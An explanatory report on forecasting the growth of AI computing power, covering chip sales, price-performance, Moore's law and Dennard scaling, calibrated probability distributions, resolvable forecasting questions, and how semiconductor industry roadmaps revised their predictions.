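# Forecasting the growth of computing power for AI, with room for a hardware stall and a breakthrough

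## Background: computing power, chip progress and calibrated probabilities

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic that computers can perform. AI developers need it to train and run their systems, and they have bought much more of it every year. Anyone planning power lines, export rules or research budgets around AI therefore needs to estimate how much compute there will be in five or ten years. Often that estimate rests on a single growth rate. For example, Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, and a planner can simply carry that rate forward.

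Small differences in the growth rate compound. Over five years, growth of 2× a year multiplies compute by 32, 2.5× by about 98, and 3× by 243. The highest result is more than seven times the lowest, and a few years of sales data cannot firmly settle which rate will hold. Rates also change. Quarterly additions grew roughly 6× in 2023, according to Epoch AI, the research group that published You's estimate, so extrapolating from that year would have overshot nearly sixfold after two more years. A growth rate alone doesn't show how likely different outcomes are. A grid operator deciding on a new line wants to know the chance that demand will be a third of the central estimate, which requires a probability distribution.

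### Compute and the arithmetic of growth

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each one an addition or multiplication. Compute can mean either a total number of operations or a capacity in operations per second, written FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at 1,979 teraFLOP/s on paper, or almost 2×10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. It lists other chips in H100-equivalents, which are multiples of that speed.

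Measured as a total, compute is the number of operations a job uses. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP. One H100 running at its rated speed would take about 8,000 years to do that many operations, and 100,000 of them would take about a month. Real runs take longer, because chips seldom get near their rated speed and training often uses more precise, slower arithmetic. The total equals the chips' combined rated speed, times the share of that speed the developer achieves, times the length of the run. Training totals can therefore grow faster than computing capacity for a while if developers train for longer.

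Both kinds of compute grow by multiplication, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios and steady growth is a straight line. A quantity that is multiplied each year by a growth factor g has a doubling time of ln 2 / ln g years and gains log₁₀ g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. At 2.5× a year, the doubling time is 0.76 years, or about nine months. The yearly gain is 0.4 orders of magnitude, which adds up to two orders of magnitude, or about a hundredfold, in five years.

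"Half the growth rate" is ambiguous. Growth of 2.5× a year is a rise of 150%, and halving that percentage gives 75%, or 1.75× a year, which is a 16-fold increase over five years. Halving the slope on a logarithmic scale gives the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6× a year, which is a tenfold increase over the same period. The second reading is generally better for forecasting compute, because it halves the number of doublings.

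### Chip generations, Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Chips improve in steps called generations, a word with two uses. A process generation is a new way of manufacturing chips, usually with smaller features. Its name is no longer a measurement. In a "5 nm" chip, the transistor gates repeat every 48 nanometres and the metal wires every 36, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. A product generation is a new family of chips on sale. In 2025, for example, Nvidia's Blackwell family largely displaced the H100 and the related H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

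In the sales data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a Blackwell B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and costs $37,000, compared with $25,000 for an H100. The B200 therefore provides 1.7 times as many operations per dollar. Its first sales came nine quarters after the H100's, so the gain is about 27% a year before adjusting for inflation. Operations per inflation-adjusted dollar is called price-performance. Because the gains arrive in steps, a lull between two product generations can look like the start of a decline. Epoch AI gives such a lull as one possible reason for faint signs of deceleration in recent chip sales.

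The best-known regularity in chip progress began as an observation about cost in Gordon Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Moore noted that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, expected the doubling to last at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum, he based the trend on just five data points.

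The doubling held, but Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the trend into its sources instead of simply extending it again. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which left about 100 for "device and circuit cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space. Little wasted space was left, and Moore expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. He saw no reason for the other two trends to weaken soon, so he forecast a slower doubling, every two years, by the end of the decade. Together, those two trends had produced a 640-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings in 16 years, which is one every 21 months. Splitting a trend into its sources and asking which of them will run out remains one of the better ways to forecast a change of slope.

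Moore's law describes growth in the number of components on a chip at which each component costs least. People often quote it as a doubling of computer performance every 18 months. Moore denied saying this and, according to The Chip Letter, attributed the figure to his Intel colleague Dave House, who had accounted for faster transistors as well as their growing number. Chip makers and their suppliers came to plan around the law, and this coordination probably helped to keep the trend going.

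The speed part of House's figure rested on separate work. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens if engineers shrink a transistor in every respect at once. They divide all its lengths by a factor κ, including the thickness of the insulating layer, divide the voltages by κ too, and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field inside the device stays as it was, so the device behaves as before on a smaller scale. The rest follows:

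- Current and capacitance each fall by κ.
- A circuit's delay varies as voltage times capacitance divided by current, so it also falls by κ.
- Power is voltage times current and falls by κ².
- Area falls by κ² as well, so the power per unit of area does not change.

With a scaling factor of κ = 5, a circuit would run five times as fast on a twenty-fifth of the power, and a chip with 25 times as many circuits would run no hotter. Dennard's group built transistors at both scales, and the measured behaviour of the two matched once the group rescaled voltage and current by five.

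They also found an exception. Just below the voltage at which a transistor turns on, a little current still leaks through, and shrinking the device does not make that leakage die away any faster. In 1974 this worried mainly designers of memory circuits. Decades later it became a general problem, because every cut in voltage brought more leakage, and designers had to stop cutting. The Chip Letter dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2006. Density and speed had improved together for some thirty years, but after that component counts kept climbing while performance rose more slowly. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard's rules to keep the heat down. That seems right for the years before 2006 but less so since, because component counts kept rising without them. This history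 is a reason for forecasters not to treat "chip progress" as one quantity.

### Forecasts as probability distributions

The simplest way to write down a probability distribution is by its quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the 10% quantile. For example, a made-up forecast of five-year growth in compute might have a 10% quantile of 20×, a median (the 50% quantile) of 100× and a 90% quantile of 500×, or about 1.8×, 2.5× and 3.5× per year. This forecast gives an 80% chance that compute will grow between 20× and 500×, a 10% chance that it will grow less and a 10% chance that it will grow more.

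That example is symmetric in ratios, with a factor of five either way from the median. A distribution with this property is often a lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal bell curve. Growth over five years is the product of many smaller growth factors, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Sums of many independent influences tend towards the bell curve, which is a reason to expect a lognormal here. Each quantile of a lognormal equals the median times exp(zσ), where σ is the spread on the logarithmic scale and z is 1.28 for the 90% quantile and −1.28 for the 10% quantile. In the example σ is about 1.26. The mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), or roughly 220×, more than double the median, because the few very high outcomes pull it up. Two people with the same distribution could therefore report "expected growth" of 100× and 220× if one gives the median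 and the other the mean.

Published intervals often have this shape, but they may not cover the uncertainty a forecaster needs. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly chip sales from 2022 on and got growth of 3.3× a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7× to 4.1×, a factor of about 1.2 on each side. The interval measures uncertainty about the average past rate, assuming steady exponential growth. It does not include the chance that the rate changes. You's later figure of 2.5× a year since 2024, which leaves out the surge of 2023, is below the interval's lower end.

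The lognormal assumes that no single influence dominates and that bad years come independently. This is an important weakness for chips, because a failure in chip technology would depress growth for several years in a row. Forecasters can allow for this with a mixture distribution, a weighted combination of several distributions, one for each scenario.

The basic test of such a distribution is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 20% probability, for example, should happen about one time in five. For a quantity like compute, the tester checks where each outcome fell in the distribution forecast for it. Over many forecasts, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall below the 10% quantile, another tenth between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on.

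A forecaster can pass this test while ignoring useful information. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting. In each round, a random number set the current conditions, and the outcome varied around that number with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster used the number, while a "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. Both passed the test, but the climatological forecaster's intervals were about 41% wider. A similar forecaster of compute would predict every five-year period from the whole history of computing, without looking at chip orders or factories under construction. Those forecasts might be perfectly calibrated and still be useless to the grid operator, who needs to know whether the next five years will differ from the average.

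The climatological forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. Gneiting's group recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration is essential because anyone can draw a narrow interval. Another forecaster in their examples sees the current conditions and issues distributions as narrow as the ideal ones, but shifts each up or down by one unit at random. In that set-up, this forecaster's 80% intervals would contain the outcome only about 60% of the time. Someone who predicted at the end of 2023 that chip sales would keep growing by 5× to 7× a year also gave a narrow range that was wrong.

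One five-year forecast has only one outcome, which reveals very little about calibration. Forecasters partly get around this by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available then, and comparing them with what happened. They can then rank forecasting methods with scoring rules, which are formulas that grade calibration and sharpness together.

### What counts as a stall, a slowdown or a breakthrough

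A forecaster can assign a probability to a "slowdown" only after defining what counts as one. The thresholds in the working definitions below are conventions, and changing a threshold changes the probability.

| Scenario | Concerns | Working definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware stall | Chips | Price-performance improves by less than 10% a year for at least three years |
| Breakthrough | Chips | A new technology lifts price-performance at least tenfold above trend within five years |
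| Slowdown | Total AI compute | Growth at less than half the recent logarithmic rate; for a 2.5× trend, below about 1.6× a year |
| Continuation | Total AI compute | Growth near the recent rate |
| Acceleration | Total AI compute | Growth clearly faster than the recent rate, through a breakthrough or through spending |

If the trend is 2.5× a year, continuation means roughly a hundredfold increase in five years, and a slowdown means less than a tenfold increase. A breakthrough that just met its definition would mean about a thousandfold increase, if spending stayed on trend. Continuation and acceleration are less precisely defined than the other three scenarios, so anyone asking for odds on them should set numerical limits first. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar three-way split for AI capabilities up to 2030 and describes slower, steady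 and much faster progress as all plausible. Those capabilities depend on more than compute.

A stall in chip progress and a slowdown in total computing power can each happen without the other. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the 2.5× yearly growth of leading AI supercomputers to 1.6× more chips and 1.6× more performance per chip. If chips stopped improving and their number kept growing as before, these machines would grow by 1.6× a year, almost exactly the threshold for a slowdown. Buyers could keep growth above that threshold, at least for some years, by spending more. If they ran short of money, growth could fall below it even while chips improved on schedule. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in the press, to derive a path on which the company's compute grows at about its historical rate until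 2028 and then more slowly because of its budget.

Total compute can also accelerate without a breakthrough in chips. It did so sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, mostly because customers bought far more chips. The new H100 contributed, but its improvement in price-performance was nowhere near tenfold. In Epoch AI's sales data, the H100 has about three times the capacity of its predecessor, the A100, at about twice the price, which is some 50% more capacity per dollar.

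## Choosing which quantity to forecast

"Compute growth" can refer to at least six quantities. The slowest-growing, chip price-performance, improves by about a third a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A forecaster who applies one quantity's growth rate to another can be wrong by orders of magnitude within five years.

Epoch AI publishes recent estimates for all six. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that laboratory spending is growing about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI.

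| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity sold per quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 | Estimate of October 2026, with Nvidia's sales to July | You |
| Installed stock | 3× | 2025 | 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| Largest data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 | 760,000 H100-equivalents, May 2026 | Epoch AI |
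| Largest training run | 5× | Since 2020 | 5×10^26 FLOP, Grok 4, 2025 | Epoch AI |
| One laboratory's spending | 4× | Since 2023 | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic | You |
| Chip price-performance | 1.35× | Long-run trend | B200: 1.7 times the H100's capacity per dollar | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |

The right quantity to forecast depends on the decision it will inform. A grid operator needs the installed stock, because every chip in service draws power. The largest training run or a leading laboratory's budget is more useful for predicting how capable the next models will be.

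Sales and stock are especially easy to confuse. Epoch AI's headline for its figure of 3.3× a year since 2022 refers to total computing capacity, but Epoch AI fitted the figure to quarterly sales. Sales and stock grow at the same rate only when growth is steady. According to Epoch AI, buyers installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024, and the stock tripled, so the additions in 2025 were twice the stock at the start of the year. If additions now grow by 2.5× a year, the stock will grow 2.67× in 2026 and 2.56× in 2027, and its growth will then settle towards 2.5×.

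The difference between stock and sales matters most in a downturn. If buyers installed only as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, sales would stop growing, but the stock would still grow 1.67×, above the 1.6× threshold for a slowdown. Sales therefore give the earlier warning. These calculations, like Epoch AI's, leave out retired chips because the stock grows far faster than it wears out. That is reasonable now but would be less so in such a downturn.

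### The factors behind growth

Total capacity is a simple product:

capacity = number of chips × performance per chip

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The combined capacity of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip must have become about 1.2 times as powerful.

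For Nvidia, the split between the number of chips and performance per chip depends on what counts as a chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 3% fewer AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but that their combined computing capacity was 2.9 times as large. Counted this way, all the growth came from performance per chip. But over that period Nvidia moved to its Blackwell family, in which each chip contains two pieces of silicon (dies). The number of dies rose by about 80%, and performance per die by about 60%. Both splits are correct, but a forecaster who extrapolates the two factors separately has to use the same definition of a chip for both.

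Money avoids this problem:

capacity = spending on chips × capacity per dollar

At Epoch AI's approximate prices, those Nvidia sales rose from $23 billion to $39 billion, or 1.7×, and capacity per dollar also rose 1.7×. The gain in capacity per dollar was unusually large for one year because customers were switching to a new generation of chips. Leading AI supercomputers provide a longer record. Their performance grew 2.5× a year, while Epoch AI estimates that their purchase cost doubled every 13 months, or 1.9× a year. Performance per dollar therefore grew 1.3× a year, close to the long-run 1.35×. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 70% of these machines' growth in performance.

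A training run has more factors. Its total number of operations is

C = K × p × s × u × T

where K is the price of all the chips the developer uses, p is the operations per second that a dollar of chips provides, s is the share of those chips assigned to the run, u is the share of their rated speed that the developer achieves, and T is the run's length in seconds. The growth factor of C is the product of the growth factors of the other five. If the forecaster starts instead from the rental bill for a single run, T drops out. A longer run costs more to rent, so spending already includes its length, and multiplying by T again would count it twice.

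The shares s and u can never exceed 1, so neither can drive growth for long. The share s is already well below 1. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute in 2025 cost about $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference (running finished models for users). At most about 60% of the money could have gone to training, and experiments took some of that.

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4× to 6×. Longer runs contributed about 1.4× and better price-performance about 1.35×. That leaves roughly 2.6× a year for spending and the two shares, so money has probably been the largest factor here too. As a rough check on the method, multiplying OpenAI's spending growth of about 3× a year by 1.35 gives about 4×. Epoch AI estimates the same growth in OpenAI's computing power in 2024 and 2025, starting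 from the electric power of its data centres.

### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer who wants to release a model on a given date can train for longer by starting earlier, but must then use older chips and algorithms. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and the developer keeps both fixed during the run. A run that starts L years before the release date is then equivalent to L × exp(−gL) years of training with the chips and algorithms available at release. This quantity is largest when L = 1/g.

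Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3× a year, so after a year developers need a third as much compute for the same result. With price-performance improving 1.35× a year, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's median estimate is also 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithmic progress were 2× a year, the best length would be about 12 months, and at 6× it would be less than six months.

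Runs would reach the limit in May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029) if they followed the trend Epoch AI fitted to 38 large language models. Some developers may therefore have reached it already. The limit is less strict than the formula implies, because developers can add new chips to a run in progress with some engineering effort.

If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Over five years, training compute would grow 580-fold instead of 3,100-fold. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The rates since 2020 imply only about a fifth, so the loss could be somewhat larger than calculated here. Developers could make up for the loss by using more chips. None of this affects sales or the installed stock, which is one reason to forecast capacity first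 and derive training runs from it.

### How the time window changes the answer

Epoch AI's two estimates of growth in chip sales differ mainly because the earlier one, 3.3× a year since 2022, includes the surge of 2023. Over five years, 3.3× a year would give a 390-fold increase, about four times as much as the other estimate, 2.5× a year. Growth rates for other quantities also depend on the period measured. Epoch AI estimates that the installed capacity of Nvidia chips grew 2.3× a year from 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that training compute for notable models has grown 4.1× a year since 2010, compared with 5× a year since 2020 for the largest language models.

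The later window seems the better basis for a median forecast of sales, since the surge followed a single event, the release of ChatGPT. But leaving out 2023 entirely would mean assuming that nothing similar can happen again. A forecaster can use 2.5× as the median and still give 3.3× a fair amount of weight.

The signs of further deceleration since 2024 in Epoch AI's data were not statistically significant, so ordinary noise could produce a bend of that size. The period contains only about ten quarters, so few that a large slowdown could easily go undetected. Suppose growth averages 2.5× a year and each quarter's sales stray from the trend by about 15%. With one line fitted to the first five quarters and another to the last five, growth would have to drop from about 3.2× to 1.9× a year before the difference passed the usual 5% test.

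The possible lull between product generations adds to the doubt. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. The first few quarters with Rubin revenue will be a much better test of further deceleration, which until then remains possible but unproven.

For records, such as the largest data centre, the end of the window matters as much as the start because the record moves in jumps. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected the Colossus 2 site to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and no other site to go meaningfully beyond it until the second half of 2027. It expected Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. On those projections, growth would be almost zero for a question that closes in June 2027 and more than 2× a year for one that closes seven months later. The 3.3× trend is also uncertain.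 It rests on ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates within plausible errors, most of the fitted rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1×.

### How the unit changes the answer

The choice of unit has a similar effect. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured NVIDIA's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s through 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI training, grew 1.62× a year, doubling every 1.43 years. The rate was 1.51× for 32-bit arithmetic and between 1.2× and 1.4× for the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, grew about 1.23× a year. At these rates, 16-bit speed would rise elevenfold over five years and bandwidth less than threefold.

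Some earlier studies put 16-bit progress at roughly 1.25× to 1.36× a year, which is 26 to 37 percentage points lower than Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Del Sozzo's group attributes the gap partly to the choice of chips, since the earlier studies covered many desktop and workstation models that AI developers seldom use. Those studies also separated ordinary arithmetic from tensor operations, which run on special circuits for multiplying matrices that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and this hid the jump in speed that came with the new circuits. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is an overestimate. It gives nearly double the rate that Del Sozzo's group found because it compares 16-bit speed on old chips with 4-bit speed on new ones, but designers cannot keep halving the number of bits.

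Most of the gap between the newer study's 1.62× a year and Epoch AI's 1.35× arises because the first measures chip speed and the second measures price-performance. Release prices doubled about every five years, or grew 1.15× a year. If the price and speed trends describe the same chips, operations per dollar grew about 1.4× a year before adjusting for inflation, which is within Epoch AI's interval of 1.25× to 1.47×. The newer study has the better sample for the speed of the chips that AI developers buy, but its rate includes one-time gains, such as the first tensor circuits, so extrapolating 1.62× may overestimate future growth.

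A chip's rated speed can also be a poor guide to the work it does. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with an index of how fast chips run models on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with little supervision. Capacity for these tasks grew 4.6×, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. Rated speed leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, all of which affect how quickly a model produces text. Measured inference capacity therefore deserves more weight in forecasts of how much work AI systems will do. However, one year of data is not enough to extrapolate from, and the record for raw capacity is much longer.

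### Writing a question that can be resolved

The question "Will AI compute keep growing at its current pace until 2030?" doesn't specify the quantity, the unit, the pace or who decides the answer. Two forecasters could give it the same probability and mean different things. A better question is "How many times as much AI computing capacity will be delivered worldwide in 2030 as in 2026?" It needs the following rules.

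| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity | H100-equivalents delivered in calendar year 2030, divided by those delivered in calendar year 2026 |
| Conversion | Divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s, without the higher ratings that assume many zeros in the data. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, first multiply its speed by its bit width and divide by eight |
| Source | Central estimates in Epoch AI's chip sales database. If it has closed, a judge named in advance applies the same rules to company filings |
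| Date | The last version published by 30 June 2031, used for both years |
| Coverage | Every chip designer in that version. A designer with no deliveries in 2026 counts as zero for that year |
| Unreleased systems | Chips count on delivery, even if the designer keeps them for its own use. Prototypes, announced products and unfilled orders do not count |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and most of its 90% intervals extend about 1.5× either side of the central estimate. An error that large would undermine a question about the absolute number of chips. It matters less for the ratio between two years, because a method that overstates both by the same proportion leaves the ratio unchanged. The errors cancel this way only if both years come from the same version of the database, since Epoch AI may revise old estimates as new evidence appears.

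The database counts chips that are ready to install, which may take months to come online. A question about working capacity would need a different source or an assumed delay. Whole calendar years are safer than quarters because Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI has to divide each fiscal quarter's sales between calendar quarters. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so a June resolution date leaves time for the final accounts and the estimates based on them.

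Asking for a growth factor instead of a yes or no produces a distribution, from which readers can calculate the probability of each scenario. Growth of 2.5× a year for four years would give a factor of about 39. A factor below 6.25 would be a slowdown. A natural threshold for acceleration would be 3.3× a year, or a factor of about 120 over four years.

Questions about training runs need a stricter rule for unreleased systems, because developers can train models without telling anyone. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run. At 5× a year, the record should be about ten times as large by the end of 2026. Either single runs have grown more slowly than that, or developers have not disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate the larger ones. A question can count only models that are publicly available by the closing date and have a published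 estimate from a named source. It then resolves on time but partly measures how open developers are about their models. Alternatively, it can count every run finished by that date, including those that developers disclose later, and resolve a year or two later. The second version is closer to what most people want to know, and the delay seems worth accepting unless the forecast has to be scored quickly.

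## What the semiconductor roadmaps predicted and how they were revised

Since 1992 the chip industry has published shared roadmaps with numerical targets up to 15 years ahead, and for most of that time it revised them every year or two. They are probably the best record of how well experts can predict chip progress, because hundreds of experts took part and wrote their numbers down. The forecasts of the early 1990s were too cautious about the size of chip features, which shrank several years sooner than predicted. The 2005 forecasts were too optimistic about clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, which never came near the published figures.

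### How the industry wrote its roadmaps

The roadmaps grew out of workshops that SEMATECH, a consortium of US chip makers, began planning in 1987. *International Technology Roadmaps*, an insiders' account by Spencer and Seidel, describes the early years. In 1991 experts from government and industry drafted a plan called MicroTech 2000 for making chips with 0.12-micrometre features by 2000, roughly one generation ahead of schedule. Chip makers thought the plan feasible but doubted it would pay. The Semiconductor Industry Association then put Gordon Moore in charge of a broader effort. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas to settle the first 15-year roadmap, which scheduled 0.12-micrometre features for 2004.

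This edition and those of 1994 and 1997 are known as the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that Moore's law, which they took to mean four times the complexity every three years, would hold for another 15 years. According to Spencer and Seidel, many experts doubted this, but the group kept the old trend because it could not agree on what a slowdown would look like. A smooth trend in the tables may therefore reflect the lack of an agreed alternative, and isn't evidence that the contributors were confident in it.

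Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the plan in 1998, and it became the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS). The 2001 edition had 839 contributors, more than half of them from chip makers and about a fifth from suppliers of equipment and materials (ITRS, 2001). A central committee drew up summary tables, and twelve working groups filled in the detail for fields such as lithography, the printing of patterns on silicon. A technology counts as "in production" once the first two companies make it in volume, so the dates apply to the industry's leaders, and most factories follow later. After 2015 the engineering association IEEE continued the work as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS).

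Colours in the tables showed how far anyone knew the way to each target:

- White meant that manufacturable solutions existed and engineers were optimising them.
- Yellow meant that solutions were known.
- Red meant that nobody knew a manufacturable solution.

The roadmap tables used red for some targets that contributors expected the industry to reach eventually, perhaps late. They also used it for targets that contributors expected the industry never to reach, because a workaround would make the target irrelevant or because progress would end. Readers could not tell from the colour which outcome the contributors expected.

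### Feature sizes that arrived early

Through the 1990s, each new set of dates for the size of the smallest features tended to be earlier than the last.

| Edition | 120–130 nm features | 100 nm features |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 1994 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
| 2001 | 2001 (already reached) | 2003 |

The 1994 roadmap predicted that features would shrink to 0.7 times their size every three years. A chart in the ITRS (2011) shows that they actually shrank that much every two years. The main reason seems to have been economic. Memory makers had been quadrupling the number of bits in each generation, which made chips larger and more expensive, and in the late 1990s many companies shrank features faster to limit chip size.

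The same change made another forecast far too high. The 1992 roadmap predicted a 16-gigabit memory chip of 1,000 square millimetres by 2007. According to the 2007 ITRS, memory chips then in production held 2 gigabits on less than 100 square millimetres. Each chip therefore held an eighth of the predicted amount, although density was higher than predicted, at more than 20 megabits per square millimetre instead of 16. The forecasters of 1992 had greatly overestimated how large a chip customers would pay for.

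The largest acceleration was in the forecast for the gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current. Gargini and Doering (2002), in *A high-level view*, compare the 1999 and 2001 editions, which they had helped to lead. In the 1999 edition, gate length was due to reach 25 nm in about 2013. In the 2001 edition, the next full one, the date was 2007. About half of this six-year shift came from a change in what the working groups counted. Chip makers had started to trim gates after printing them, so the 2001 edition listed both a "printed" length and a shorter "physical" length. The 2007 date is for the physical length, and the printed length was due to reach 25 nm in 2010.

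The new date was also too early. The working groups later adjusted the trend to measurements of real chips, which put the physical gate at 29 nm in 2009 instead of the 20 nm listed in the 2007 edition. At the slower pace in the 2011 ITRS, the gate would reach 25 nm by about 2011, four years after the date set in 2001 and two years before the one set in 1999. The 1999 forecast was therefore closer, and the 2001 revision was based too heavily on a few fast years.

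The 2001 edition tightened some targets but relaxed the one for insulation between a chip's metal wires. This insulation is measured by its dielectric constant, which should be as low as possible, and the 1999 edition had set a target of 1.6 to 2.2 by 2005. One reason for the change was that designers had found better ways to arrange the wires. Gargini and Doering describe it as more selective scaling, with effort going to the parameters that most improve products.

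### The Red Brick Wall

By 1999 the tables contained so much red around the 100 nm generation that the industry spoke of a "Red Brick Wall", which might block further scaling by 2005. The 2001 ITRS brought the wall's possible date forward to 2003. The obstacle was tied to the 100 nm generation, which had also moved from 2005 to 2003, so the earlier date was not a sign of growing pessimism.

One of the hardest problems was the insulating layer under the gate. By 2001 manufacturers had thinned it to less than 2 nm, which is thin enough for electrons to pass through by quantum tunnelling. The remedy was a "high-k" material, which can be thicker than silicon dioxide and have the same electrical effect. Contributors to the 2001 edition thought low-power chips might need it by around 2005. By 2006 the roadmap date for high-performance chips was 2010, and the 2007 edition moved it up to 2008, according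 to Imai (2008), who presented the changes for the Japanese working group on transistors. Manufacturers largely stopped thinning the layer until the new material was ready, and Intel launched chips with it in 2007.

Scaling continued despite the red cells of 1999. Memory features reached 59 nm in 2008, close to the trend, and logic chips kept shrinking too. But the red cells did mark a real problem, because the transistor leakage behind them helped to end the rise in clock speeds.

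### Clock speeds that never came

The table shows the clock speeds, in gigahertz, that three editions listed for the fastest parts of a processor.

| Edition | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 28.8 | – |
| 2005 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 23.0 | 39.7 | 73.1 |
| 2007 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 12.4 |

The 2005 ITRS raised the 2001 edition's clock speed forecasts, although the clock speeds of real processors had already begun to level off. It predicted that clock speed would grow by about 17% a year until 2020. Two years later, the roadmap's design group halved the starting value and cut the growth rate to 8%. Together, these changes reduced the 2020 forecast to about a sixth of the old one, with a factor of two from the lower starting value and a factor of three from the slower growth. The 2011 edition lowered growth again, to about 4% a year, though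 it also changed how it measured clock speed.

Even these figures were too high. Frazzoli (2020) notes in *Semiconductor industry now “barely in the 18 nm generation” according to IEEE*, a summary of the 2020 IRDS, that processors still ran at a few gigahertz that year. If "a few" means five, the 2005 edition's forecast was too high by a factor of about 15 and the 2007 edition's by about 2.5.

#### Why heat set the limit

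A circuit uses energy each time it switches, because it has to charge a small capacitance. For a whole chip, the switching power is roughly

P = a × C × V² × f

where a is the share of circuits that switch at each step, C is their total capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Dennard's rules depended on lowering V with each generation. Suppose instead that the voltage stays fixed while everything shrinks by a factor of 1.4, which is about one generation. Each circuit has 1.4 times less capacitance and switches 1.4 times as often, so it uses as much power as before. Twice as many circuits now fit on the same area, and the chip produces twice as much heat.

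Leakage stopped the supply voltage from falling further. When the supply voltage falls, the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on has to fall too, or the circuit slows down. Each tenth of a volt cut from the threshold lets roughly ten times as much current leak. Variation between chips made this worse. In slides, the chip designer Naffziger (2006) showed chips whose top speeds differed by a factor of 1.25 while their leakage differed more than threefold. Raising the voltage to recover speed sharply increased power use, which grows with the square of the voltage.

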